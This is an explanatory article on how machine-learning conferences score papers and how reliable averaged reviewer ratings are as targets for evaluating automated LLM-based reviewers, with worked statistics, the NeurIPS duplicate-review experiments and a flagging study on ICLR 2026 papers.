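# Averaged peer-review scores as a test of automated reviewers

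## How conference reviewers score papers and how the scores are averaged

In peer review, other researchers judge a piece of work before a journal or conference publishes it. Much of the influential work in machine learning appears at conferences, and others follow the example of three large ones: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Each paper usually has three or four reviewers. Each reviewer writes comments and gives the paper a single number, the overall rating. The average of these ratings is the paper's mean rating.

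Researchers now build automated reviewers, language-model systems that read a paper and return a review, a score or an accept/reject verdict. They usually test one by running it on papers that a conference has already reviewed and comparing its scores with the reviewers' mean ratings. What a good match proves depends first on how those mean ratings were produced.

### One paper's passage through review

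For ICLR 2026, which had a submission deadline of 24 September 2025, software picked three reviewers for each paper. The area chair, a senior reviewer who oversees the paper and recommends acceptance or rejection, could replace two of the three and had to add a fourth by hand, according to ICLR's guide for senior area chairs. ICLR wants at least three good reviews per paper. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, found that about two thirds of ICLR papers in 2024 and 2025 had exactly four reviews.

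The timetable in ICLR's reviewer guide gave reviewers from 10 October to 1 November to read the papers and write their reviews, without knowing who the authors were. The reviews went out on 11 November. The authors then had until early December to respond in a rebuttal, revise the paper and discuss it with the reviewers, who could change their ratings. The reviewers and area chair had another week to confer without the authors, with a video meeting if the paper was borderline. The area chair then had to write a meta-review, a short text giving a recommendation and the reasons for it, and a senior area chair compared recommendations across area chairs to keep standards roughly consistent.

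ICML and NeurIPS follow the same stages with small differences. In 2026 ICML limited authors and reviewers to three rounds of exchange, each of at most 5,000 characters, and required every reviewer to write a final justification. NeurIPS piloted an early meta-review, which authors receive before they write their response, and announced the pilot in *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026).

Kargaran and colleagues found that during the discussion at ICLR 2025, reviewers raised 23% of ratings and lowered about 1%, and the average rating rose from 4.78 to 5.15. Because each paper has several reviewers, about half of the papers ended with a higher mean. Most of the changes happened near the acceptance line, and nearly a fifth of the papers in the top 30% before the discussion were no longer there afterwards. The average gap between two reviewers of the same paper also shrank by 9 to 10%. The best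 predictors of a change were the reviewer's own first rating and the other reviewers' ratings. There was no control group of reviewers who never saw their colleagues' scores, so it is unclear how much of the change came from persuasion by the authors and how much from pressure to agree.

All three conferences run their reviewing on OpenReview, a website that displays only the latest version of each rating. This complicates tests of automated reviewers. A tester who downloads the public ratings and gives a model the original PDF is comparing a judgment based on that PDF alone with ratings that reviewers settled on after the authors responded, and sometimes after seeing a revised paper. Kargaran and colleagues have the earlier ratings because they saved a copy when the reviews came out.

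In the middle of the ICLR 2026 discussion, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the papers. Reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment followed. ICLR (2026) reset all ratings to their values before the authors' response, froze the discussion and gave every paper a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. The 2026 ratings therefore date from before the discussion, while those from 2024 and 2025 date from after it, so a dataset that pools the three years mixes the two kinds.

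A paper's mean rating doesn't determine whether it is accepted, so the two are separate pieces of data. NeurIPS (2026) advises area chairs not to focus too much on the scores and to look carefully at the comments instead. An area chair may even overrule a unanimous panel, though this seldom happens and the justification has to be as thorough as a full review.

### The rating forms

The scale that NeurIPS used in 2014 is a good place to start, because each number came with a description of the paper and a statement of how the reviewer would vote. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, reprint it; they ran the conference's programme that year. In shortened form:

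| Rating | The paper | The reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Top 5% of accepted papers, seminal | Might stop reviewing for NeurIPS if it is turned down |
| 9 | Top 15% of accepted papers, strong accept | Will fight for acceptance |
| 8 | Top 50% of accepted papers, clear accept | Argues for acceptance |
| 7 | Good paper | Votes to accept, would not mind losing |
| 6 | Marginally above the threshold | Tends to accept |
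| 5 | Marginally below the threshold | Tends to reject |
| 4 | OK, but not good enough | Votes to reject, would not mind losing |
| 3 | Clear rejection | Argues for rejection |
| 2 | Strong rejection | Will fight for rejection |
| 1 | Trivial, wrong or already known | Might stop reviewing for NeurIPS if it gets in |

A rating on this scale is partly a judgement of the paper and partly a vote on whether to accept it. The top three ratings also rank the paper against accepted ones, even though NeurIPS told reviewers to score in absolute terms. Anyone who averages the ratings assumes, without any guarantee, that the step from 5 to 6, where the vote changes from reject to accept, is the same size as the step from 8 to 9.

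Reviewers in 2014 had to comment on quality, clarity, originality and significance but did not score them. They gave only an overall rating, a two-point score for likely impact, and a confidence score from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (absolutely certain). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the 2021 NeurIPS form, which still had a ten-point scale. The current forms add aspect scores, each rating one quality of the paper from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent).

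| Conference | Overall rating | Aspect scores |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014, 2021 | 1 to 10 | none |
| ICLR 2024, 2025 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 | soundness, presentation, contribution |
| ICLR 2026 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | soundness, presentation, contribution |
| NeurIPS 2025, 2026 | 1 to 6 | quality, clarity, significance, originality |
| ICML 2026 | 1 to 6 | soundness, presentation, significance, originality |

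A 6 was a mild recommendation to accept at NeurIPS in 2014 and still is at ICLR, but at ICML and NeurIPS in 2026 it is the highest rating, meant for a technically flawless paper. The wording of the ratings also varies by conference and year. In 2026 both six-point scales used 3 and 4 for close calls, and reviewers were asked to give these scores sparingly, but a 4 was a "borderline accept" at NeurIPS and a "weak accept" at ICML. ICML's "weak accept" meant leaning towards acceptance with rejection still possible in 2025, and a solid paper that others are likely to build on in 2026.

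ICLR's rating scales skip numbers. On the 2026 scale, 2 means reject, 4 marginally below the acceptance threshold, 6 marginally above it, and 8 "accept, good paper", according to labels in copies of reviews posted by Pangram, a company that detects AI-written text. The scale has no midpoint, so an undecided reviewer has to lean one way. The two borderline ratings were 5 and 6 in 2024 and 2025, but 4 and 6 in 2026. A reviewer who switches from one borderline rating to the other therefore moves a paper's mean twice as far as before, and a one-point error is now half the gap between those ratings instead of the whole gap.

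NeurIPS asks reviewers to apply the aspect criteria differently to different kinds of paper. A theory paper needs sound proofs and should not lose marks for lacking experiments, whereas a paper built around a practical use has to show that the use is real. A 3 for quality therefore means somewhat different things from one paper to the next. Reviewers also choose the overall rating themselves, with no formula linking it to the aspect scores. At ICLR, the overall rating correlates most strongly with contribution, then with soundness. Kargaran and colleagues found that when ICLR 2025 reviewers changed an overall rating, they changed nothing else on the form in 71% of cases. Many public aspect scores therefore date from the first reading, even though the reviewer later changed the overall rating.

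### From four ratings to one number

The mean rating is the sum of the overall ratings divided by the number of reviewers. One of the ICLR 2026 papers on Pangram's site, about training language models on preferences between groups of answers, has ratings of 2, 6, 4 and 4:

(2 + 6 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 4.0

Suppose the authors persuade one of the reviewers who gave a 4 to raise the rating to 6. The mean rises to 4.5, because with four reviewers, a change in one rating moves the mean by a quarter as much. If the reviewer who gave the 2 had moved to 6 instead, the mean would be 5.0, a rating that no single reviewer could have given. Four ratings on the 2026 scale can produce only 21 different means, half a point apart, so ties are very common among thousands of papers.

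An alternative to the mean is the median, which is the middle rating or, with four reviewers, the midpoint of the middle two. For this paper it is also 4. One extreme rating affects the median less than the mean. If the 2 becomes a 4, the mean rises to 4.5 and the median stays at 4. But with so few ratings, a change in one can move the median sharply. If one of the original 4s becomes a 6, the median rises from 4 to 5.

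A tester can also give more weight to confident reviewers by multiplying each rating by the reviewer's confidence score and dividing the total by the sum of the confidence scores. All four reviewers in the example stated a confidence of 4, so the weighted mean equals the plain mean. If the reviewer who gave the 2 had stated a confidence of 5 and the others 3, the weighted mean would be 52/14, or about 3.7.

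Reviewers who state higher confidence tend to agree more with each other, although NeurIPS tells area chairs that stated confidence may be "more a measure of personality" than of the review's quality. *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review* (Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) found that in the ICLR 2023 reviews, the correlation between two reviewers of the same paper rose from 0.24 when both stated a confidence of 2 to 0.49 when both stated 5. Only 10% of reviewers stated 5. Confident reviewers also tend to give lower ratings, a pattern that Kargaran and colleagues found again in later years, so weighting by confidence will usually lower the averages slightly.

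Measuring reviewers' reliability would be better than asking them about it. If each reviewer's rating scatters around the paper's true score with a standard deviation σ, and nobody is biased, the best weights are proportional to 1/σ². For n reviewers, the expected squared error of the simple mean is the sum of the σ² divided by n². With the best weights, it falls to 1 divided by the sum of the 1/σ². For three careful reviewers with σ = 1 and a careless one with σ = 3, the expected squared error is 12/16 = 0.75 for the simple mean and about 0.32 for the weighted mean. The gain was smaller when Zahorodnii and colleagues tried the method on a 2023 neuroscience conference where abstracts had about nine reviews each. They estimated each reviewer's reliability from the other abstracts that person had scored, and the error fell from 0.055 to 0.046. They measured the error against the average of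 all the reviewers' scores for an abstract, which is only a substitute for the true score and includes any error the reviewers share.

Some reviewers are harsher than others, and NeurIPS chairs have corrected for that since at least 2005. Cortes and Lawrence used a model that splits each score into three parts, y = f + b + ε, where f is the part common to all the paper's reviewers, b is the reviewer's offset (how high or low they tend to score), and ε is that reviewer's own opinion of that paper. Subtracting b gives the calibrated score. In 2014 the offsets made up only about 9% of the variance, so the correction was modest.

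Both methods require knowing which reviews came from the same person. ICLR's public data don't include this information, so tests on ICLR papers mostly use the plain mean instead.

### Why most test data come from ICLR

NeurIPS and ICML publish the reviews of accepted papers, but publish those of rejected papers only if the authors opt in. NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) also contain this rule. A test set built from either conference would have too few rejected papers, and only ones whose authors were willing to make the reviews public. ICLR publishes the reviews, author replies and decisions for all papers, including rejected ones, under a licence that allows reuse. Kargaran and colleagues collected more than 19,000 papers and 74,000 reviews from the 2024 and 2025 rounds alone. The 2026 round produced another 76,139 reviews.

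Much of what is known about automated reviewers rests on reviewing practices at one conference in one field. Testers also have to decide whether to include withdrawn papers. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers from ICLR 2026, and in the two previous years withdrawn papers had lower average ratings than rejected ones (4.07 against 4.79). ICLR reports an acceptance rate of 27.4%, which is 5,355 of all 19,525 valid submissions, but it accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that reached a decision. The share of accepted papers in a test set, known as its base rate, therefore depends on which papers testers include, and they can easily make that choice without noticing.

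### What testers compare the machine with

The least processed target is a single reviewer's rating. It is noisy because reviewers of the same paper often disagree, but it is useful as a baseline. The tester leaves one human reviewer out of the average and checks whether the automated reviewer's score is closer to the average of the remaining scores than the held-out reviewer's score is. The mean rating is the most common target for systems that return a score.

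Automated reviewers that return a verdict of accept or reject need the conference's decision as their target. That decision depends on factors the ratings leave out, such as the area chair's own reading of the paper and how many papers the conference can accept.

The last target is the presentation tier. Conferences give a few accepted papers a talk (an oral), sometimes mark out a larger group as spotlights, and show the rest as posters. Average ratings rose with tier in the ICLR data for 2024 and 2025, from 6.26 for posters to 7.24 for spotlights and 7.74 for orals. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that at NeurIPS 2021, senior area chairs and programme chairs chose the tiers together and also considered factors other than ratings, such as a paper's interest to a broad audience. The top tiers are small. NeurIPS 2021 had 55 orals among 9,122 submissions, and Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue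 Overview* lists 223 orals, 5,120 posters and no spotlights.

### How testers measure a match

For scores, take four papers with mean ratings of 3, 4, 5 and 8, to which a model gives 5, 6, 7 and 8.

- Correlation (Pearson's r) is a measure of how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Here it is 0.96.
- Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) is the same measure applied to the order of the papers. The model puts the four in the panels' order, so it is 1.
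- Mean absolute error is the average distance between the two scores, whichever is higher. Here it is (2 + 2 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 1.5 points.

A model can thus rank papers perfectly and still be far too generous.

Testers often use the AUC (area under the curve) when the model returns a score but the target is the decision to accept or reject. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper gets a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting half. If a model gives 7 and 5 to two accepted papers and 6 and 3 to two rejected ones, it ranks the accepted paper higher in three of the four pairs, so its AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

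In an example with accept-or-reject verdicts, a conference accepted three of ten papers. One model accepts two of those three and wrongly accepts one of the other seven. Another model rejects all ten.

| Measure | First model | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match, and because most papers are rejected, a model can score well by rejecting every paper. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the model accepts (2/3) and the share of rejected papers that it rejects (6/7). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's acceptances that were right) and recall (the share of accepted papers that it found). This kind of average stays low if either value is low, and here both are 2/3. Cohen's kappa measures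 agreement beyond what chance would produce. Two judges who each accept three papers in ten at random would agree 58% of the time, so the first model's 80% accuracy gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

Some testers instead report macro F1, the average of the F1 for acceptances and the F1 for rejections. The first model gets a macro F1 of 0.76, and the model that rejects everything still gets 0.41.

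## How far independent reviewers agree

An automated reviewer can match a paper's mean rating only as closely as a second group of human reviewers would. NeurIPS has twice tested how closely separate groups of reviewers agree by sending the same papers to two of them.

### The NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021

In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence picked about a tenth of the 1,678 NeurIPS submissions for double review. They divided the reviewers at random into two halves, shared out the area chairs so that both halves had a similar range of expertise, and had each half review the chosen papers independently. Each of these papers therefore had two committees, each made up of a panel of reviewers and an area chair. *A Retrospective on the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (Lawrence, 2021) reports that, of the 166 papers reviewed twice, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and the two disagreed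 on the other 43 (25.9%).

Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of them. The real committees disagreed on fewer, but their rate was still closer to chance than to full agreement.

People usually remember the result as the share of accepted papers that would have been rejected if NeurIPS had run its reviewing again. That share is about half, because the two committees made 87 acceptances between them and in 43 of those cases the other committee rejected the paper. John Langford, in Communications of the ACM in 2015, called this share the "arbitrariness" of the process and put it at about 60%. His figure is higher because he used a lower acceptance rate. If each committee accepts a share *a* of the papers and they disagree on a share *d*, then *d*/2*a* of the accepted papers change. The 22% acceptance rate Langford used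 gives 0.26/0.44 = 0.59, but the committees in the experiment accepted 26% of their papers, which gives 0.49.

Beygelzimer and colleagues, the programme chairs of NeurIPS 2021, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They assigned two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers to each paper in a tenth of the submissions, then randomly divided the chairs and reviewers between two copies of the paper. No senior area chair handled both copies. The committees did not know about the experiment, but the papers' authors did because they had to answer two sets of reviews.

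| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Splits expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' mean scores | 0.55 | 0.586 |

The figures show no sign that reviewing at NeurIPS became noisier between the two experiments, though many researchers believed it had and the conference had grown more than fivefold. But the 2014 sample was small. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, puts the 95% interval for the 2014 split rate at 19.2% to 32.6%, so a change of a few points in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

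The 23.0% split rate for 2021 could be adjusted up or down. It includes 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews, and a withdrawn paper cannot produce a split. Huang points out that without them the rate is 203 out of 764, or 26.6%. The rate could also be lower, because area chairs could mark a recommendation as one that might move up or down a level. It falls to 16.0% if agreement includes a rejection paired with a poster that "can be bumped down", or a poster paired with a rejection that could move up.

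The committees' mean ratings correlated at 0.575 when the reviews first came out and at 0.586 at the end. Correlations of this size largely explain why half the accepted papers would change. If both sets of means follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.586, and each committee accepts its top 22.7%, the committees would split on about 22% of papers, and 49% of the accepted ones would change. This calculation is not in the paper. A moderate correlation is enough to separate strong papers from weak ones, but a conference has to draw its line among many papers with similar scores.

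Agreement was much worse on the top tiers. The committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or spotlights, with only three in common. Of the papers one committee chose for these tiers, the other left out 89%, compared with 97% if the picks were random. All six papers that one committee chose for talks were ordinary posters for the other, and 26 of the 48 spotlight choices were rejected by the other committee. Some of this disagreement is expected when so few papers are selected. The same bell-curve calculation gives about seven papers in common, and the difference between seven and three is too small to support a strong conclusion.

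After the decisions, area chairs and senior area chairs saw the other committee's reviews and answered questions about 99 of the 203 split papers. In 48% of the answers, they said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Some splits had a definite cause, such as a wrong proof or closely related earlier work that only one committee had noticed. For 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

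One weakness is that authors did not always treat the two copies alike. In 50 cases they commented only on the copy with the higher average score, which could have made the committees more likely to disagree. But NeurIPS accepted just two of those papers, so commenting on only one copy can explain very few of the disagreements.

The written reviews overlapped less than the scores might suggest. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used a language model to break the reviews of 298 papers from the 2021 experiment into single claims and match them between committees. The other committee also made 34.3% of reviewers' claims at some level of detail, and 11.9% in practically the same form. General judgements, such as that the work is incremental, overlapped more (40.4%) than specific points, such as a missing baseline (30.9%).

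Most of these papers had seven or eight reviewers across the two committees. A single reviewer raised about a fifth of the issues that all the reviewers found, a single committee raised 57%, and 81% of the issues appeared in only one review. The language model may have missed some matches, and the sample contains only papers that NeurIPS accepted. Even so, the ratings are noisy partly because reviewers of the same paper are largely weighing different faults.

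### What goes into a score

Reviewing papers twice takes a lot of time, so most estimates of agreement come from the ordinary reviews of a single panel. For example, the 2014 calibration model divides each score into a shared part f, the reviewer's offset b and the reviewer's personal opinion ε.

Nobody can observe the three parts separately, but they affect the scores in different ways. Two scores for the same paper tend to move together because they share f, as do two scores by the same reviewer on different papers because they share b. Whatever is left over is ε. According to *reviewer calibration for nips* (2014), the organisers assumed that each part follows a bell curve, which leaves only an overall average and three variances to estimate. They chose the values that made the conference's about 6,000 scores most probable.

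Lawrence reports fitted variances of 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for ε. About 46% of the variation in scores therefore came from the part that reviewers share (f), 9% from how harsh or generous each reviewer was (b), and 46% from personal opinion (ε). Without b, the split is almost even, and Lawrence describes a score as roughly 50% objective and 50% subjective.

"Objective" here means only that reviewers share the judgment. So f includes any fashion or prejudice common to every reviewer, while an insight that only one expert had is part of ε, however sound it is. Whether f correlates with anything outside the reviews, such as later citations, is a separate question.

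### From one reviewer to a panel

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between papers as reviewers jointly see them. For one reviewer in 2014 it was

ρ₁ = 1.28 / (1.28 + 0.24 + 1.27) = 0.46

or 1.28/2.55 = 0.50 after calibration. This is also the correlation to expect between two reviewers of the same paper.

Averaging helps because the reviewers share f but not the rest. If k reviewers score a paper independently, their mean contains all of f and only 1/k of the noise variance. Dividing the variance of f by the new total gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

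ρₖ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

In ICLR's public data nobody can separate b from ε, so both count as noise. The usual estimate of reliability is then the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares the variation between papers with the variation within them. Take three papers with two reviewers each, whose ratings are 4 and 6, 6 and 8, and 2 and 4. The variance within each paper is 2. The paper means are 5, 7 and 3, with a variance of 4, and multiplying by the number of reviewers puts this on the same footing as the first figure: 8. The ICC for one reviewer is

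(8 − 2) / (8 + (2 − 1) × 2) = 0.60

and for the mean of two it is (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same answer: 2 × 0.60/1.60 = 0.75.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, did this calculation for the 8,655 ICLR 2025 papers that their authors had not withdrawn. The ICC was 0.327 for one reviewer. The papers had 4.05 reviewers on average, so the reliability of the mean rating is

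(4.05 × 0.327) / (1 + 3.05 × 0.327) = 0.663

About a third of the variation in ICLR's mean ratings is therefore still noise after averaging.

Other estimates for ICLR are similar. Zahorodnii and colleagues found a correlation of 0.361 between pairs of reviewers in 2023. Huang's estimates for 2017 to 2025 are somewhat higher: 0.58 in 2017 and between 0.38 and 0.48 in the years since, including 0.43 in 2025. The 2025 figure is higher because Huang estimated agreement on a continuous scale underlying the few ratings the form allows, and included withdrawn papers, whose lower scores widen the spread between papers and raise the apparent agreement. Without withdrawn papers, Huang's figure for 2025 is 0.37.

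Huang also simulated pairs of committees from these estimates. With each year's actual number of reviewers, the two committees in a pair disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over the nine years. In the simulations for 2025, the disagreement rate fell from 30.3% with two reviewers to 26.7% with three and 24.2% with four, so each extra reviewer helped less than the one before.

### The noise ceiling

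Imagine a machine that returns f exactly for every paper. Its scores would still not correlate perfectly with the mean ratings, because the means contain noise that has nothing to do with the paper. The two have only f in common, so their covariance is the variance of f. Dividing this by both standard deviations gives

Var(f) / √(Var(f) × Var(mean)) = √(Var(f) / Var(mean)) = √ρₖ

The noise ceiling is the correlation with the mean ratings expected of a perfect predictor of reviewers' shared judgement. It equals the square root of the panel's reliability. Huang and Zhou put it at 0.815 for ICLR 2025, so a machine whose scores correlate at 0.6 with the mean ratings has reached about 74% of the ceiling for that set of papers. The ceiling would be different for a set with a different spread of quality. A machine could exceed the ceiling only by luck or by picking up something about the particular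 reviewers.

With the ICLR 2025 figure for one reviewer, panels of other sizes would have these ceilings:

| Reviewers | Reliability of the mean | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 19 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Raising the reliability of the mean score to 0.9 would take 19 reviewers per paper, more than any conference will recruit.

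The same reasoning gives the expected correlation between a held-out reviewer and the mean of the others. Both are noisy, so it is √(ρ₁ × ρₘ), where m is the number of remaining reviewers. At ICLR 2025, m averages 3.05, so ρₘ is 0.597 and the expected correlation is √(0.327 × 0.597) = 0.44. Huang and Zhou measured 0.445. They used a rank correlation, while the formula is for Pearson correlation, so the close match is partly luck, but the simple model evidently describes these ratings well.

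Matching a held-out human is much easier than reaching the ceiling. A perfect predictor of f would reach √0.597 = 0.77 against the same three remaining reviewers. The human scores much lower because a single rating has its own noise in addition to the noise in the target.

### Why separate panels agree less than the formula predicts

All the ICLR figures come from comparing reviewers on the same panel, while the NeurIPS experiments compared reviewers on different panels. The two sets of results are not quite consistent.

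Lawrence's retrospective presents the 2014 results as consistent: the model makes a score about half subjective, and the duplicated papers show a correlation of about 50%. But the first figure is about one reviewer and the second is about the averages of whole panels, which ought to agree much better. The calculation that follows is a new one from the published figures. Assume three reviewers on each panel. With offsets removed, the correlation between the two panels' means should be

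1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75

The model's reliability of 0.50 for one reviewer predicts a correlation of 0.75 between means of three reviewers (or 0.72 with the offsets left in), but Cortes and Lawrence observed 0.55. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a correlation of 0.55 implies a reliability of only 0.55/(3 − 2 × 0.55) = 0.29 for one reviewer. If the panels had four reviewers, the mismatch is larger, because the predicted correlation rises to 0.80 and the implied reliability falls to 0.23. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with 166 papers the 95% interval around 0.55 runs from about 0.43 to 0.65.

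Discussion within panels may make reviewers appear to agree more than they would independently. According to Lawrence's timeline, reviewers in 2014 had two weeks to discuss the papers before the authors replied and another two weeks afterwards. Suppose discussion moves one panel's ratings from 4, 6 and 8 to 5, 6 and 7, and a second panel's ratings of the same paper from 2, 4 and 6 to 3, 4 and 5. The ratings within each panel are now closer together, but the panel means are still 6 and 4. Anyone who sees only one panel will take the narrower spread as a sign that the reviewers see the same quality in the paper, and will expect a new panel to see it too.

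On present evidence, discussion explains some of the gap but may not explain all of it. If it pulls reviewers towards their panel's mean without moving the mean, it would have to shrink the differences between their scores by about 26% to turn a true reliability of 0.29 into an apparent 0.50. Even at the top of the interval, with a correlation of 0.65, the required reduction would be about 16%. Kargaran and colleagues measured a reduction of only 9 to 10% at ICLR. Discussion may have had more influence at NeurIPS in 2014 than at ICLR, and Lawrence does not say at which stage the organisers took the scores for the model. Reviewers on one panel could also resemble each other from the start, for instance if an area chair recruits extra reviewers from a small circle.

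Other evidence supports the idea that discussion increases agreement within panels without making their scores more repeatable. In the 2021 experiment, the correlation between committees barely changed, from 0.575 for initial ratings to 0.586 for final ones. Pier and colleagues found a stronger effect in 2017, when four mock grant panels scored the same applications. After discussion, reviewers within a panel agreed more, but the panels agreed less with each other. Fogelholm and colleagues stated their finding on medical research grants in the title of a 2012 paper, *Panel discussion does not improve reliability of peer review*.

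Huang found the same mismatch using a model fitted to single panels. Based on ICLR 2021 ratings, the model predicts a correlation of 0.669 between the mean scores of two separate panels of four. The correlation observed at NeurIPS that year was 0.586, with an average of 3.88 reviewers per paper, which is close to the model's prediction of 0.603 for panels of three. Unanimous panels were also more common than the model predicts. In 2020, for example, they made up 24% of panels rather than the predicted 19%, as one would expect if reviewers' scores had moved together.

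Huang also considers two other causes, the differences between ICLR and NeurIPS papers and the randomness that area chairs add. Building the area chairs' randomness into the simulation raises the split rate from 21.9% to 25.7%, close to the 26.6% that NeurIPS observed. But area chairs act after the reviewers have given their scores, so their randomness can't explain why the scores themselves agree less than predicted.

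A ceiling of 0.815 is probably too high for tests of automated reviewers. A model that reads only the PDF cannot know what position a particular panel would reach through discussion, so it can predict only the part of the score that any panel would share. The ceiling for that part is 0.74 from the 2014 experiment and 0.77 from the 2021 one, calculated as the square root of the correlation between separate panels.

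ICLR has never duplicated its reviews in this way, but a rough correction is possible. If discussion shrank the gaps between reviewers by 9.5% and did not change the panel means, the ICC for one reviewer before discussion was about 0.26 instead of 0.327, and the ceiling is about 0.77. The true correction could be smaller, because some reviewers may have changed their scores in response to good answers from the authors, and a different panel might have done the same.

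### Journals and grant panels

Agreement is similarly low among journal reviewers. In 2010 Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel pooled 48 studies of journal reviewing, covering more than 19,000 manuscripts, and found an average reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer, about the same as at ICLR. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.17. The 2021 NeurIPS decisions have a kappa of about 0.34 (1 − 23.0/35.1), but those are the decisions of whole committees, which should be more consistent than one referee's recommendation. Bornmann and colleagues also found that larger studies tended to report less agreement, so the older and smaller ones probably overstated it.

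Agreement can be much lower than this. At the 2023 Conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience, where authors reviewed each other's abstracts, Zahorodnii and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.161 between pairs of reviewers. They tried several standard ways of putting reviewers on a common scale, and none raised the correlation above 0.19. So differences in how harshly reviewers scored accounted for only a small part of the disagreement, as at NeurIPS in 2014.

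Reviewers agreed least in a study of grant applications. In 2018 Pier and colleagues reported on 43 reviewers who had rated applications from a pool of 25, following the US National Institutes of Health's procedure. Two ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of two different applications.

All 25 applications, however, had eventually won funding, 16 of them at the first attempt. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee argued in 2021 that we should expect a result of zero from such a sample. They found that reviewers agreed reasonably well across the full range of applications to two funders. When they looked only at the best applications, using the same reviewers' ratings, the estimates of agreement often dropped to zero.

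In the variance model, reliability is the shared variance divided by the total variance, so choosing similar papers lowers it by shrinking the differences between papers without making reviewers any less noisy. At ICLR 2025, the shared part was 0.327 of the total variance and noise was 0.673. In a subset of papers with only a quarter of the original variance in f, the reliability of one reviewer would fall from 0.327 to 0.082/(0.082 + 0.673) = 0.11. Low reliability in a narrow set of papers, such as a test set that contains only accepted papers, is therefore weak evidence that reviewers can't tell good work from bad.

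## The view that averaged scores are a usable target for limited purposes

Defenders of the mean rating concede that it is noisy but argue that an average of three or four ratings is good enough for some specific uses.

Part of their case is that averaging removes some of the noise from individual reviewers, and that testers can measure what is left. The remaining noise tends to make a machine look worse than it is. If a machine's scores correlate at 0.52 with mean ratings whose noise ceiling is 0.8, the scores' correlation with the reviewers' shared judgement is about 0.52/0.8 = 0.65.

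The rest of the case depends on how the scores are used. If a conference wants to flag weak papers for a second look, low scores need to go mainly to papers that reviewers would reject. The scores don't have to rank the good papers correctly or come close to any paper's actual rating. Georgantas (2026) makes and tests this argument in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*. Following professional standards for educational testing, the study gathers evidence for one reading of a low score (the paper is weak by the conference's standards) in one use (deciding which papers need human attention).

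### A test of flagging on ICLR 2026 papers

Georgantas founded and runs AIPR, the commercial reviewing system that the study tests. In AIPR, a language model reads a paper's PDF with a rubric of about 2,200 words and scores five qualities from 0 to 100. A fixed formula combines these into an overall score. A second pass checks the comments against the paper and looks for missing citations. The system uses only prompting, with no training on reviews or decisions.

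The sample was 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, balanced by tier: 150 rejected papers, 100 posters and 50 orals. GPT-5.4-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored all of them, and GPT-5.4, which the commercial product uses, scored 100. Both models read the PDF as first submitted. The human ratings also apply to that version, because ICLR reset them after the leak of reviewers' names.

Georgantas made the results easier to trust by publishing the hypotheses, main measures and exclusion rules before comparing any scores with outcomes, and by using a model, GPT-5.4, whose training data end in August 2025. That was before the submission deadline and months before the decisions came out, so the model could not have memorised the decisions. Seventy of the papers had been online as preprints before that cutoff, but excluding them only changes the AUC from 0.82 to 0.83.

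| | GPT-5.4-mini, 300 papers | GPT-5.4, 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, accepted against rejected | 0.82 (0.78 to 0.87) | 0.87 (0.79 to 0.93) |
| Rank correlation with the mean rating | 0.52 (0.43 to 0.59) | 0.60 (0.45 to 0.71) |
| Rejected papers in the lowest-scoring fifth | 90% of 59 papers | 100% of 15 papers |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, and the fifths are uneven because many papers tied. In the larger sample, the share of rejected papers fell from 90% in the lowest fifth to 77%, 45%, 35% and finally 18% in the highest. Only two of the 59 papers in the lowest fifth were orals. Length explains little of this, since the scores had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with word count. The AUC was 0.86 for papers on which the reviewers mostly agreed with each other and 0.79 for the rest, as expected if noise in the human ratings lowers the AUC.

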